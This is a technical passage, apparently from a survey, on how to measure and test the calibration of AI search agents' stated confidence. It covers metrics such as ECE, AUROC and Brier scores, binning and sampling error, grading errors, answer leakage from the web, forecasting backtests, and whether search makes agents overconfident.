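The rescaled agent also has an AUROC of 0.73, because rescaling left the order of the answers unchanged. An agent could halve all its confidence values, or squeeze them all between 98% and 99%, and keep the same AUROC.

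AUROC is also a poor guide to what a user gains by keeping only the more confident answers. Measuring that gain requires the accuracy at each level of coverage (the share of answers the user keeps). Selective risk is the share of kept answers that are wrong.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Share right | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those at 95% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Those at 95% or 80% | 70% | 51% | 49% |
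| All | 100% | 39% | 61% |

A user who needs nine right answers out of ten can't get them from this agent at any threshold, which an AUROC of 0.73 would not reveal. (If the agent itself decides when to decline, one also has to count how often it declines questions it could have answered.)

Some papers average the risk over all levels of coverage to get the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which studies how the method of measuring confidence affects results, describes the AURC as the average error when answers are kept in order of confidence. The overconfident agent has an AURC of 0.46 with ties broken at random. An agent with the same 39 right answers would get 0.61 if its confidence were useless and 0.25 if it ranked every right answer above every wrong one. A more accurate agent gets a lower AURC even if its confidence is no more informative,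 so the raw figure reflects both accuracy and how informative the confidence is.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration because it doesn't measure whether the confidence numbers are meaningful. Their view is right for a user who sees one answer at "95%" and has no record of the agent's past results. A developer who has that record can correct the numbers, but how well they rank correct answers above wrong ones still limits their usefulness. Good calibration doesn't make up for poor ranking, or the reverse, which is why *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after a model reasons, reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together.

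### Average confidence in wrong answers

Xuan and colleagues use another measure in part of their study, the mean confidence on incorrect predictions. For the overconfident agent it is

(16 × 95% + 18 × 80% + 27 × 30%) / 61 ≈ 62%

Average confidence in wrong answers is easy to understand, and it is appealing because confident errors are the most likely to mislead a user. Its ideal value is zero only for an agent that always knows when it is wrong. When a calibrated agent gives answers 60% confidence, 40% of them are wrong, so it has 60% confidence in those wrong answers. The rescaled agent is perfectly calibrated on these questions and still has 32% average confidence in its wrong answers, compared with 39% for the constant agent.

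Ranking agents by their average confidence in wrong answers can even put them in the wrong order. An agent that always says 90% and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its average confidence in its wrong answers is also 90%, so it looks much worse than the overconfident agent.

Xuan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing versions of an agent only on questions that every version got wrong, so the questions are equally hard for each. But if searching makes an agent right more often, the agent has good reason to be somewhat more confident overall, including on questions where the search goes wrong. Higher confidence on these questions shows that the agent has become more confident in its errors. Showing that it is miscalibrated also requires data on its right answers.

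Here are the measures for the three agents, which all give the same 100 answers:

| Measure | Overconfident (95/80/30%) | Constant (39%) | Rescaled (60/40/10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.304 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Share right among the 40 most confident | 60% | 39% (random choice) | 60% |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 62% | 39% | 32% |

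The Brier score and the mean confidence on wrong answers both rank these three agents sensibly. However, mean confidence on wrong answers would wrongly rank the calibrated agent that always says 90% below all of them. The Brier score would not, but it doesn't show why the agents' scores differ. The constant agent scores better than the overconfident one because it is better calibrated, and worse than the rescaled one because it is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. You need Murphy's split, or both ECE and AUROC, to see these reasons.

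### How much of the gap is chance?

The calculations so far have treated the shares of right answers as exact. In a real test, they are estimates from a limited number of questions, and each group in a reliability diagram contains even fewer.

If a group contains *n* answers and the agent's true accuracy in that group is *a*, the observed share of right answers has a standard error of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). With 50 answers and 60% accuracy, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 370 answers in that group.

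Chance also makes calibrated agents look miscalibrated. Suppose an agent gives 50 answers at 60% confidence, and its true accuracy on such questions is 60%. It will rarely get exactly 30 right; it might get 27 or 34, and either result counts as a gap in ECE. The average size of the gap is about 0.8 standard errors, or 5.5 percentage points. Averaging over many groups does not remove this error, because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel.

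The rescaled agent had an ECE of 0 only because the example's numbers were chosen to produce it. If the agent's true chances of being correct were 60%, 40% and 10%, fresh tests of 100 questions with the same group sizes would give an average ECE of about 0.06. Roelofs and colleagues showed the same upward bias in a million simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 images and 15 groups, the measured ECE was consistently well above the true value of zero. They found that the bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models, so small tests overstate ECE most for the best-calibrated agents.

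Small differences between published figures may be due to chance. In Lee and colleagues' test of 300 questions, the calibration errors of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were 31.9 and 37.9 points. GPT-5.5's accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and its calibration error has about the same margin if the agent gives most answers similar confidence. The difference between these two agents could therefore be mostly chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's error of 17.7 points is too far below both for chance to be a plausible explanation.

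### Choosing the groups

In the example, the agent used only three confidence values, so each value was its own group. If an agent uses 40 different values, the tester has to pool some of them. Lee and colleagues divide the scale into five equal ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, as does *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of long searches. Xuan and colleagues use ten groups.

Others sort the answers by confidence and put equal numbers in each group. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image recognition, used groups of 100 for its RMS calibration error, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 proofs in theoretical computer science, used groups of 40. With groups of 100, the 100 answers in the example would form a single group, so the RMS error would equal the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

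Wide groups can hide miscalibration. Suppose an agent gives 50 answers at 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives another 50 at 81% and gets 96% of them right. Its confidence is 15 points off in both sets. But if a single group covers 80–100%, its average confidence and accuracy are both 88%, and the ECE is 0.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, pooling predictions into groups can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They also found this effect when they tested a corrected image classifier on 25,000 images, enough to make chance a minor problem. With 15 groups, the measured error was about 0.02, but finer groups showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

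Dividing confidence into five equal ranges is especially risky for search agents, because so many of their answers fall into the top range. In *BrowseConf*'s results, 95% to 99% was among the most used confidence ranges for every model. If nearly all of an agent's answers are above 80% confidence, ECE with five ranges is close to the difference between average confidence and accuracy. It would miss a large difference in accuracy between answers at 85% confidence and answers at 97%.

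Narrow groups have the opposite problem of making a calibrated agent look miscalibrated, because each group contains fewer answers and its accuracy depends more on chance. For a calibrated agent that is right 60% of the time, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 4 points in a group of 100 answers and 12 points in a group of ten. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of groups grows with the size of the test, and that groups with equal numbers of answers give less biased results than groups covering equal ranges of confidence. They suggest increasing the number of groups for as long as accuracy doesn't fall from one group to the next more confident one.

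Their method also led to better decisions. For each of ten image classifiers, they used different versions of ECE to choose among three ways of correcting the confidence. The standard version, with 15 equal ranges, matched their best estimate of the right choice for three classifiers, while their own version matched it for seven.

Search agents tend to state confidence in round numbers, which makes equal-sized groups awkward. If the tester sorted the overconfident agent's answers by confidence and split them into groups of 40, the second group would contain all 30 answers at 80% and ten of the answers at 30%, and the tester would have to choose which ten. Giving each stated value its own group is simpler, with neighboring values merged where there are too few answers. The tester should fix the rule before looking at the results, since it would otherwise be easy to pick the grouping that makes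 a favored agent look best.

Grouping also affects Murphy's split. If the 95% and 80% answers share a group, the three terms add up to 0.310, although the Brier score is still 0.304. Siegert attributes this mismatch to replacing each answer's confidence with its group's average, which in effect scores a slightly different agent. Grouping doesn't affect the Brier score or AUROC, because neither uses groups.

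### Intervals and corrections

A bootstrap interval is the usual way to show how much a measure might vary by chance. The evaluator draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the measure. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the overconfident agent, the interval for ECE is about 0.23 to 0.41, and the AUROC is 0.73, plus or minus about 0.09. A hundred questions are enough to show that this agent is badly overconfident, but not to measure its discrimination precisely.

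The draws should follow the structure of the data. If the agent tried every question five times, each draw should take a question with all five attempts, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues measured calibration at several checkpoints within a run, so they drew whole runs. They also refitted any correction to the confidence in every repetition, since otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the correction.

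To compare two confidence methods on the same answers, one should calculate the difference between them in each draw. A draw that happens to contain many easy questions affects both methods, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* uses this approach to compare a model's stated confidence with a score based on the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer.

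Bootstrap intervals don't remove the bias in ECE. The rescaled agent has a measured ECE of 0, but its bootstrap interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.12 because nearly every draw creates some gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. The interval excludes 0, so a reader might wrongly take it as proof that the agent is miscalibrated. Lin and colleagues warn that their own intervals do not adjust for grouping or small samples, and their protocol requires a comparison with a calibrated baseline. Such a baseline can be a simulated agent that states the same confidence values and gets each answer right with the stated probability. For the values 95%, 80% and 30%, the simulated agent has an average ECE of about 0.05, far below the 0.32 in the example.

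Another option is to subtract the expected effect of chance. Kumar and colleagues studied a correction from meteorology for the squared RMS calibration error, which replaces each group's squared gap with

(*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ)² − *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)/(*n*ₖ − 1)

The last term estimates how large the squared gap would be on average if the agent were calibrated. In the example, the correction lowers the RMS error only from 0.330 to 0.321, because the gaps are much too large to be due to chance. The correction matters much more when the gaps are small. Kumar and colleagues prove that with the correction, the number of answers needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the square root of the number of groups, rather than to the number of groups itself. The corrected value can be negative, as it is for the rescaled agent, whose results match its confidence more closely than a calibrated agent's would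 on average.

ECE needs a different correction because it uses absolute gaps. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes one that Kumar and colleagues proposed. The correction treats each group's observed accuracy as the center of a bell curve, calculates how much random variation around that center would increase the average gap, and subtracts the increase. For the overconfident agent, the correction is almost zero because each gap is more than three standard errors wide. Roelofs and colleagues found that a debiased estimate works best for well-calibrated models and their own method works best for miscalibrated ones. The tester doesn't know in advance whether the agent is well calibrated, so reporting both estimates would be sensible when the result is close to zero.

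The rescaled agent's Brier score of 0.195 also needs a correction if it is used to estimate how well rescaling would work on new questions, because the values of 60%, 40% and 10% were fitted to the same 100 answers used to test them. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (Bröcker, 2012) shows that this kind of calculation overestimates how well a corrected forecaster could perform. In the example, the expected score on new questions would be closer to 0.21. The difference is small with three groups, but it grows quickly if a separate correction is fitted to each of dozens of confidence values.

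### Which measures to report

Developers often report no calibration measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed technical reports and model cards from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores. Most of those benchmarks already mark answers right or wrong, so to measure calibration the developers only needed to record the model's confidence too.

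A test report for a search agent should at least include accuracy, average confidence, a reliability table with the number of answers in each group, the Brier score, and AUROC. It should also give the Brier score of an agent that states the same confidence for every answer on the same questions, because the comparison shows whether the tested agent's confidence is useful without adjustment. If people will act only on the more confident answers, the report should add accuracy at a few levels of coverage. ECE allows comparison with other papers and should be reported with the grouping rule and the value a calibrated agent would get by chance. All of these figures need uncertainty intervals, and a hundred questions are usually too few to rank agents with similar calibration.

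## How should a test of an agent's confidence be set up?

The set-up of a test can distort both the confidence an agent states and the marks its answers get. An agent can look overconfident because the testers picked only very hard questions, or well calibrated because it found the answer key online.

### Questions

A calibration test needs questions whose answers a grader can check, because unreliable grading makes the comparison with confidence unreliable. BrowseComp meets this requirement. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) describes it as a set of 1,266 questions designed to be hard for both people and language models but with short, verifiable answers.

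That difficulty makes almost any stated confidence look excessive. Without search, GPT-4.1 answered 3.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. At that accuracy, an agent's average confidence can be at most 3.9 percentage points too low but up to 96 points too high. An agent that gave every answer 30% confidence would be 26 points overconfident. Such a test can't show whether the agent is underconfident on ordinary questions.

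The distortion is worse if the testers keep only questions that a model has already failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent answers 1,000 draft questions. It gives 80% confidence on 500 of them and gets 400 right, and 20% on the other 500 and gets 100 right. The testers keep the 500 questions it got wrong, of which 100 had 80% confidence and 400 had 20%. If the agent gives the same answers and confidence again, its average confidence on this set is 32% and its accuracy is zero. Filtering with a different model distorts the result less, but still distorts it if the two models tend to fail on the same questions.

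A good test uses questions that range from easy lookups to ones few agents can answer. Results should be given separately for each level of difficulty, because overconfidence at one level can cancel out underconfidence at another in the overall score.

Some questions should have no answer, because otherwise the test can't show whether an agent gives high confidence to an invented one. A tester can write such questions with a false premise, for example by asking for the thirteenth poem in a collection of twelve. The correct response is that there is no such poem, and any title is wrong. Removing the supporting documents from a search collection, as *LiveBrowseComp* did, is a slightly different test, because the answer still exists and a model that learned it in training can be right to state it with confidence.

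The tester also has to decide in advance how to score an agent that declines to answer. Otherwise an agent could improve its calibration score by skipping hard questions. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, gives each declined yes-or-no question a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. This is less suitable for open questions, where most guesses may be wrong and 50% would be a high probability. It is simpler to ask for a best guess and a probability every time, and to record separately whether the agent would have declined.

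### Live web or fixed collection

Most users' agents search the live web, so a live test comes closest to real use. But pages change, and search companies don't disclose how they rank results, so two agents tested a month apart may face different conditions. Pages also fail to load. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates dead links, blocked pages and unreadable formats from errors of reasoning, such as ignoring useful evidence. A calibration test should log these failures separately but still count the affected answers, since an agent that couldn't open the decisive page ought to be less confident. Earlier tests can also affect later ones. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a LessWrong post, describes how agents' searches can leave traces on the web that later agents find.

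A fixed collection avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues built theirs from BrowseComp in four stages:

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. The model failed on 124 questions, which left 1,142.
2. They downloaded the pages and dropped 137 questions for which at least one page was unavailable.
3. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passages that supported each clue and judged whether the documents together were enough to answer the question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. 830 questions passed.
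4. To add misleading documents, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each query. These "hard negatives" are often on topic but don't support the answer.

The resulting collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has on average 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 contain the final answer, and about 76 hard negatives. A document can contain the answer implicitly. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone wrote, a page that lists seven papers contains the answer even if the number 7 doesn't appear.

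With the collection fixed, a tester can change the retriever and the agent independently. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a classic method that matches keywords, and 70.1% with a neural retriever that matches by meaning. Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents directly, and it answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 14.6% when it searched with BM25. Most of its errors in the search test therefore came from failing to find the evidence rather than misreading it.

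The labels also let a tester sort an agent's wrong answers by whether it ever retrieved a document containing the right one, then compare its stated confidence in the two groups. An agent that states 90% in both isn't lowering its confidence when its search fails. On the live web, testers can't know for certain which documents the agent missed.

A fixed collection also has drawbacks. Some documents may hold relevant evidence without being labeled, and the selection may favor pages that o3 finds easily. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google search, about ten points lower than with the better retriever on the fixed collection, so its confidence on the collection may not carry over to the web. The agents' tools also affect accuracy. The agents normally saw only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each document, and for 13.5% of questions, every document containing the answer was cut off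 before the answer appeared. A tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. An agent should be less confident when it can read only the start of each document, but only if it has information about that limit.

### Leaked and memorized answers

An agent searching the live web may find the test itself. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, which covers Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). For about 3% of the questions, agents found the data set with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data and models. Accuracy on these questions fell when the site was blocked.

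Blocking one site is not enough for older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical tests and looked for pages that contained both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved such a page for 24% of the questions. Its answers were right 19% of the time just before it found the page and 79% just after. The 19% underestimates the agent's ability, because turns without an answer counted as wrong. Pages that contained only the question didn't consistently help. Neither did search results whose addresses merely pointed to a test or an exam site, so a list of suspicious addresses is a poor measure of how much contamination affects scores.

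Comparing accuracy with and without search can fail to show that an agent found the test answers online. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. Its accuracy was already 97% without search, so it had little room to improve and reached 99% with search. But its confidence on those 60 questions could reflect having seen the answers.

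Leaks can make an agent seem less overconfident and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an agent always states 90% confidence and gets 40% of clean questions right. If a fifth of the test leaks and the agent gets 95% of the leaked questions right, its overall accuracy is 51%, and its apparent overconfidence drops from 50 points to 39. Now suppose another agent states 40% on every clean question, which is calibrated but uninformative, and 99% whenever it finds the answer key. With the same leaks and the same accuracy, its AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.68 because it recognizes the answer key, even though it still can't tell which of its answers to clean questions are right.

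Models can also learn answers in training. Without a retriever, o3 answered 19.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 26.2%, while no other model exceeded 7.5%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training data for these two models included BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues) reports that agents could answer up to 44.5% of the original BrowseComp questions without tools. Some of these answers may come from ordinary knowledge, since larger models remember more obscure facts. In either case, an agent's confidence on these questions is a poor measure of how it judges evidence it has found.

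The tester should report results side by side for the questions that the model can answer closed-book and those it can't. Deleting the first group would again select for failure, though more mildly, because high confidence was often justified on those questions.

A private set of questions gives a more direct check. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, released 30% of its cases and held back the rest. Its developers built two systems to cheat, one with the released answers in its prompt and one trained on them. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. A similar drop in another agent would suggest contamination, provided the two sets are equally hard.

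### Grading

An exact-match grader accepts only the wording in the answer key, so it rejects a correct answer that gives a date in another format. A language model used as a judge can recognize such variants, but it may also accept an answer that is close but wrong. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Even modest grading errors bend the calibration curve. If a share *a* of answers is truly right, and the grader rejects a share *m* of right answers and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones, then

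observed share right = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The table applies this to a perfectly calibrated agent.

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Strict grader (rejects 15% of right answers) | Lenient grader (accepts 10% of wrong answers) | Both errors at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76.5% | 91% | 86% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 19% | 14% |

The strict grader makes the agent look 13.5 points overconfident at the top of the scale, where search agents give most of their answers. The lenient grader raises measured accuracy most where true accuracy is low, so it makes overconfidence look smaller. If an agent states 90% confidence and is right 30% of the time, its measured accuracy with this grader is 37%. If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, the calibration curve flattens, and a calibrated agent looks overconfident at the top of the scale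 and underconfident at the bottom.

Errors in the answer key, like a strict grader, cause correct answers to be marked wrong. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, an agent that always finds the truth scores about 95%. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of how to train and test search agents, describes a case that combines several of these problems. While working on a BrowseComp question, an agent came across a public report that the key misspelled the surname "Smollett". The agent noted the correct spelling, but the judge still marked its answer wrong, for unclear reasons.

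Testers can correct for the judge's errors by hand-checking a sample of both accepted and rejected answers. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the answers in some confidence group, and people find that 98% of the accepted answers and 10% of the rejected ones are right. The share of right answers in the group is then 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.10, or about 63%. Testers should make this correction separately for high and low confidence, since the judge may make different errors on each. The judge should also not see the stated confidence, which might sway it.

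### The confidence prompt

A confidence test partly measures the effect of the prompt's wording. *BrowseConf* first instructs the agent to "Assume all questions can be answered" and forbids it to report that it found no answer. The agent then gives its answer, followed by a whole number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is that the answer is correct, with no explanation.

This instruction helps measure calibration because the agent has to attempt every question, including the hard ones. But it also tells the agent that an answer exists, which real users can't guarantee. The agent then has more reason to trust its best candidate than if it had to consider a false premise. On questions without an answer, the instruction is false. *BrowseConf* used the instruction both with and without the request for confidence, so its effect on the numbers is unknown. A neutral prompt would ask for the most likely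 answer, allow "there is no answer" as a response, and ask for the probability that the chosen answer is correct.

Asking agents to state their confidence doesn't seem to make them less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.5% on BrowseComp when it had to state its confidence, compared with the 30.0% its developers had reported. This is only one comparison, and the two set-ups may have differed in other ways.

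Some agents cannot give a confidence figure when asked. Search-R1, a model trained to search, has a fixed output format with no place for one, so Chen and colleagues could not report a calibration error for it. If an agent sometimes omits the figure, the tester should report how often, and not fill in a default such as 50%. Repeating a sample of the questions with a differently worded prompt would show the tester how much the results depend on the wording.

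### The same questions with and without search

To find out what searching does to confidence, the tester has to give the agent the same questions with and without search. Different sets of questions would mix the effect of search with differences in difficulty. For each agent,

change in overconfidence = change in average confidence − change in accuracy

If search raises an agent's average confidence from 60% to 90% and its accuracy from 20% to 60%, its overconfidence still falls from 40 percentage points to 30. A third run, with the evidence documents already in the prompt, shows how confident the agent is when it doesn't have to find the evidence itself.

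A single run in each setting is not enough to draw conclusions about individual questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on the same 287 forecasting questions in four settings: without search, with a news archive, with filtered web search, and with both sources. Where a model's three forecasts with search differed in quality, the one using both sources was the best in 32% of cases, in the middle in 36% and the worst in 32%. This is about what one would expect if the three forecasts were repeated runs with the same information. Averages over many questions and several runs are much more reliable.

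### Confidence during the run

An agent that has to decide whether to keep searching needs good confidence estimates before it finishes. Lin and colleagues propose measuring these with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At each checkpoint, for example after every step, the agent states the probability that its run will end in success. The tester pairs each probability with the final outcome, so a five-step run that ends in a right answer contributes five pairs, all with the outcome 1. TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE of all these pairs, pooled across runs. Long runs have more weight because they contribute more checkpoints. Lin and colleagues also report a version that weights every run equally.

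Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two Wikipedia articles, with at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per task. The baseline was a simple statistical model that predicted success only from the number of steps taken so far.

| Test | TC-ECE, stated confidence | TC-ECE, step count | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step count |
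|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, both models' stated confidence was clearly worse than the step count on both measures. Llama's even tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, the differences for Qwen were too small to be conclusive. Gemini's confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones better than the step count did, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, twice Qwen's, even though Gemini answered more questions correctly.

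The step count is informative because easy tasks finish early. Among Qwen's HotpotQA runs, 77% of those that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. An agent that keeps stating the same probability therefore becomes overconfident as the run goes on. The comparison model must not use the run's total length, which is unknown while the agent is still working. Including it inflated the AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.562 to 0.645.

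Pooling all the checkpoints gave an error of 0.125 and hid a large change over the course of the runs. At the first step, Qwen2.5-32B's average stated probability of success on HotpotQA was 17 points below its success rate, and at the sixth it was 32 points above. Calculating expected calibration error (ECE) for each step didn't reveal the change either. The largest error at any one step was 2.3 times the pooled error, but a simulated calibrated agent typically had a ratio of 2.2 by chance. Only the signed gap, average confidence minus the success rate at each step, revealed the change.

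All four models became more overconfident late in their runs. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was 12 points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. Gemini and Llama were overconfident from the start. It is still unknown whether the same happens in long web searches, because the HotpotQA runs averaged only about three steps and ALFWorld involves no web search.

Testers also have to switch off any rule that stops the agent once it is confident enough. Otherwise, the later checkpoints would come only from runs in which confidence had stayed low.

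### Forecasting questions

Questions about the future prevent leaked answers, because no page can contain an outcome that hasn't happened yet. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four agents search the web and give probabilities before each of the tournament's 104 matches. The agents agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market.

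However, the agents could look up betting odds, which may partly explain why they agreed so often. *Do Your Own Research* hides the market price for this reason. When models could see the price, every one of them, from a small untrained model to Claude Opus 4.5, moved its forecast to the market's without reliably beating it. A test with visible prices therefore mostly measures copying, and an agent that copies a well-calibrated market will look well calibrated.

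With live forecasts, the tester must wait for the results. A backtest avoids the wait by asking about events that have already happened and letting the agent see only what was public before a chosen date. Wang, Wang and Deng used July 1, 2026 as the date. Their questions cover nine areas, including company earnings, drug approvals and elections, and the agents answer each question with a probability of "yes".

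With access to both the archive and the filtered web, GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, although their Brier scores were similar (about 0.17 and 0.18). A constant forecast of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. Search improved the Brier score of all eight models and the ECE of all but Qwen3.6-35B, whose ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139. On 54 questions that matched contracts on the prediction market Polymarket, the best agents did about as well as the market price, which they couldn't see.

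GPT-6 Astra's result may be as good as this test can show. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spread 287 forecasts evenly over the ten groups, its ECE would average about 0.06 by chance. Claude Opus 5.5's error is probably too large to be due to chance alone. These estimates treat the questions as independent, but all the questions start from the same date and 77 concern finance, so one strong quarter on the stock market could determine many of the answers at once.

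Backtests can leak later information in ways that live forecasts can't. A search engine's date filter is unreliable because an old address may now show updated text, and today's rankings and page summaries can reflect later events. Wang, Wang and Deng had a language model check the text of each page without seeing the question, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found 14 that contained later information but had passed the check. Searching only an archive of pages saved before July 1, which can't leak in this way, produced about four fifths of the average improvement from search. Every model did slightly better with the filtered web than with the archive, so any effect of leaks on accuracy is probably small.

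Other clues are harder to remove. The program that ran the GPT models gave them the current date, which could have revealed that the outcomes were already known. Some of the question writers could see the outcomes. The model's training data must also end before the forecast date, so a set of questions becomes unusable for newer models trained on later data.

Good calibration on forecasts may not carry over to looking up facts. A forecaster weighs incomplete evidence about an uncertain event, whereas a search agent with a hard factual question often has to judge whether it found the right page. Forecasting questions can therefore usefully supplement a test with gold answers but not replace it.

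### A compact protocol

1. Before the first run, fix the questions, the prompt, the search budget, the grouping rule and the scoring of declined answers.
2. Use several hundred questions at different levels of difficulty, including some without an answer. Don't select them by whether the tested agent fails.
3. Compare agents on a fixed collection with the same retriever, then repeat part of the test on the live web.
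4. Run each question several times closed-book, with search, and with the evidence supplied.
5. Keep some questions private. Search the logs for pages that contain both a question and its answer, and report results with and without the affected questions.
6. Ask for the most likely answer and the probability that it is true, and allow "there is no answer".
7. Hide the stated confidence from the grader, and hand-check accepted and rejected answers at both high and low confidence.
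8. If confidence will guide the search, record it during the run. Report the signed gap at each stage and compare the agent with a step-count baseline.
9. Add forecasting questions dated after the model's training data ends, and hide market prices. In a backtest, include a run that uses only pages saved before the forecast date.

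## Does searching make agents overconfident?

Searching usually makes an agent both more accurate and more confident. It makes the agent more overconfident only if confidence rises more than accuracy does. Two studies report that search makes calibration worse, and a third found that search usually improves it. The studies disagree mainly because they used different measures and questions of different difficulty, but one of them also has figures that can't all be correct. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are partly out of date.

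### Confidence in wrong answers

Xuan and colleagues compared three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B. One answered without outside sources, one could search but had no extra training, and one was trained to search with rewards for right answers. The researchers averaged each version's confidence in its answers to the questions that all three got wrong. They then made the same comparison on mathematics problems with a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run Python programs.

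Each cell below gives the average confidence in those wrong answers, with accuracy on all questions in brackets.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% (15.5%) | 90.1% (34.3%) | 94.8% (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% (18.7%) | 91.1% (22.4%) | 96.7% (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% (12.2%) | 91.5% (4.4%) | 86.8% (18.2%) |
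| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% (15.7%) | 90.4% (5.8%) | 87.9% (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% (63.4%) | 91.3% (48.6%) | 89.0% (77.0%) |

Confidence in wrong answers rose at every step with search and fell at every step with code. The difference between the first and last versions was statistically significant for both tools.

Xuan and colleagues think this is because code can fail visibly, while a search rarely does. A faulty program often stops with an error message, so the model can tell that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns something, even if it is irrelevant or insufficient. The results also tend to share words with the query, so they can look like support when they aren't.

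This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The search agents answered factual questions and the code agents solved mathematics problems, so the difference could come from the questions rather than the tools. Much of the rise in the search agents' confidence came with training. On Natural Questions, access to search added 2.2 points of confidence and training added another 4.7. On HotpotQA, they added 5.2 and 5.6 points. Rewards for right answers may be partly responsible, although similar training coincided with lower confidence in the code agents.

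Coding agents can be badly overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a GPT agent and a Claude agent estimated whether finished coding work would succeed. Their expected calibration errors were 0.42 and 0.37. The agents tended to note the work's strengths and rarely tried to show that it was wrong, so they would get little benefit from a tool that can reveal failures.

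An agent can become more confident in its wrong answers without becoming more overconfident overall. If search raises a calibrated agent's accuracy from 20% to 60%, its confidence can triple even on the questions it still gets wrong.

Xuan and colleagues give no calibration error for the closed-book version of Qwen2.5-3B. If its average confidence on all of Natural Questions was close to the 88% it gave its wrong answers, it was overconfident by roughly 72 points. The trained search version had an ECE of 52.8 points on the same questions, so the gap probably shrank by about 20 points because accuracy almost tripled. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose much less and the gap hardly changed, from an estimated 67 points for the closed-book version to a reported ECE of 69.9 points for the trained search version.

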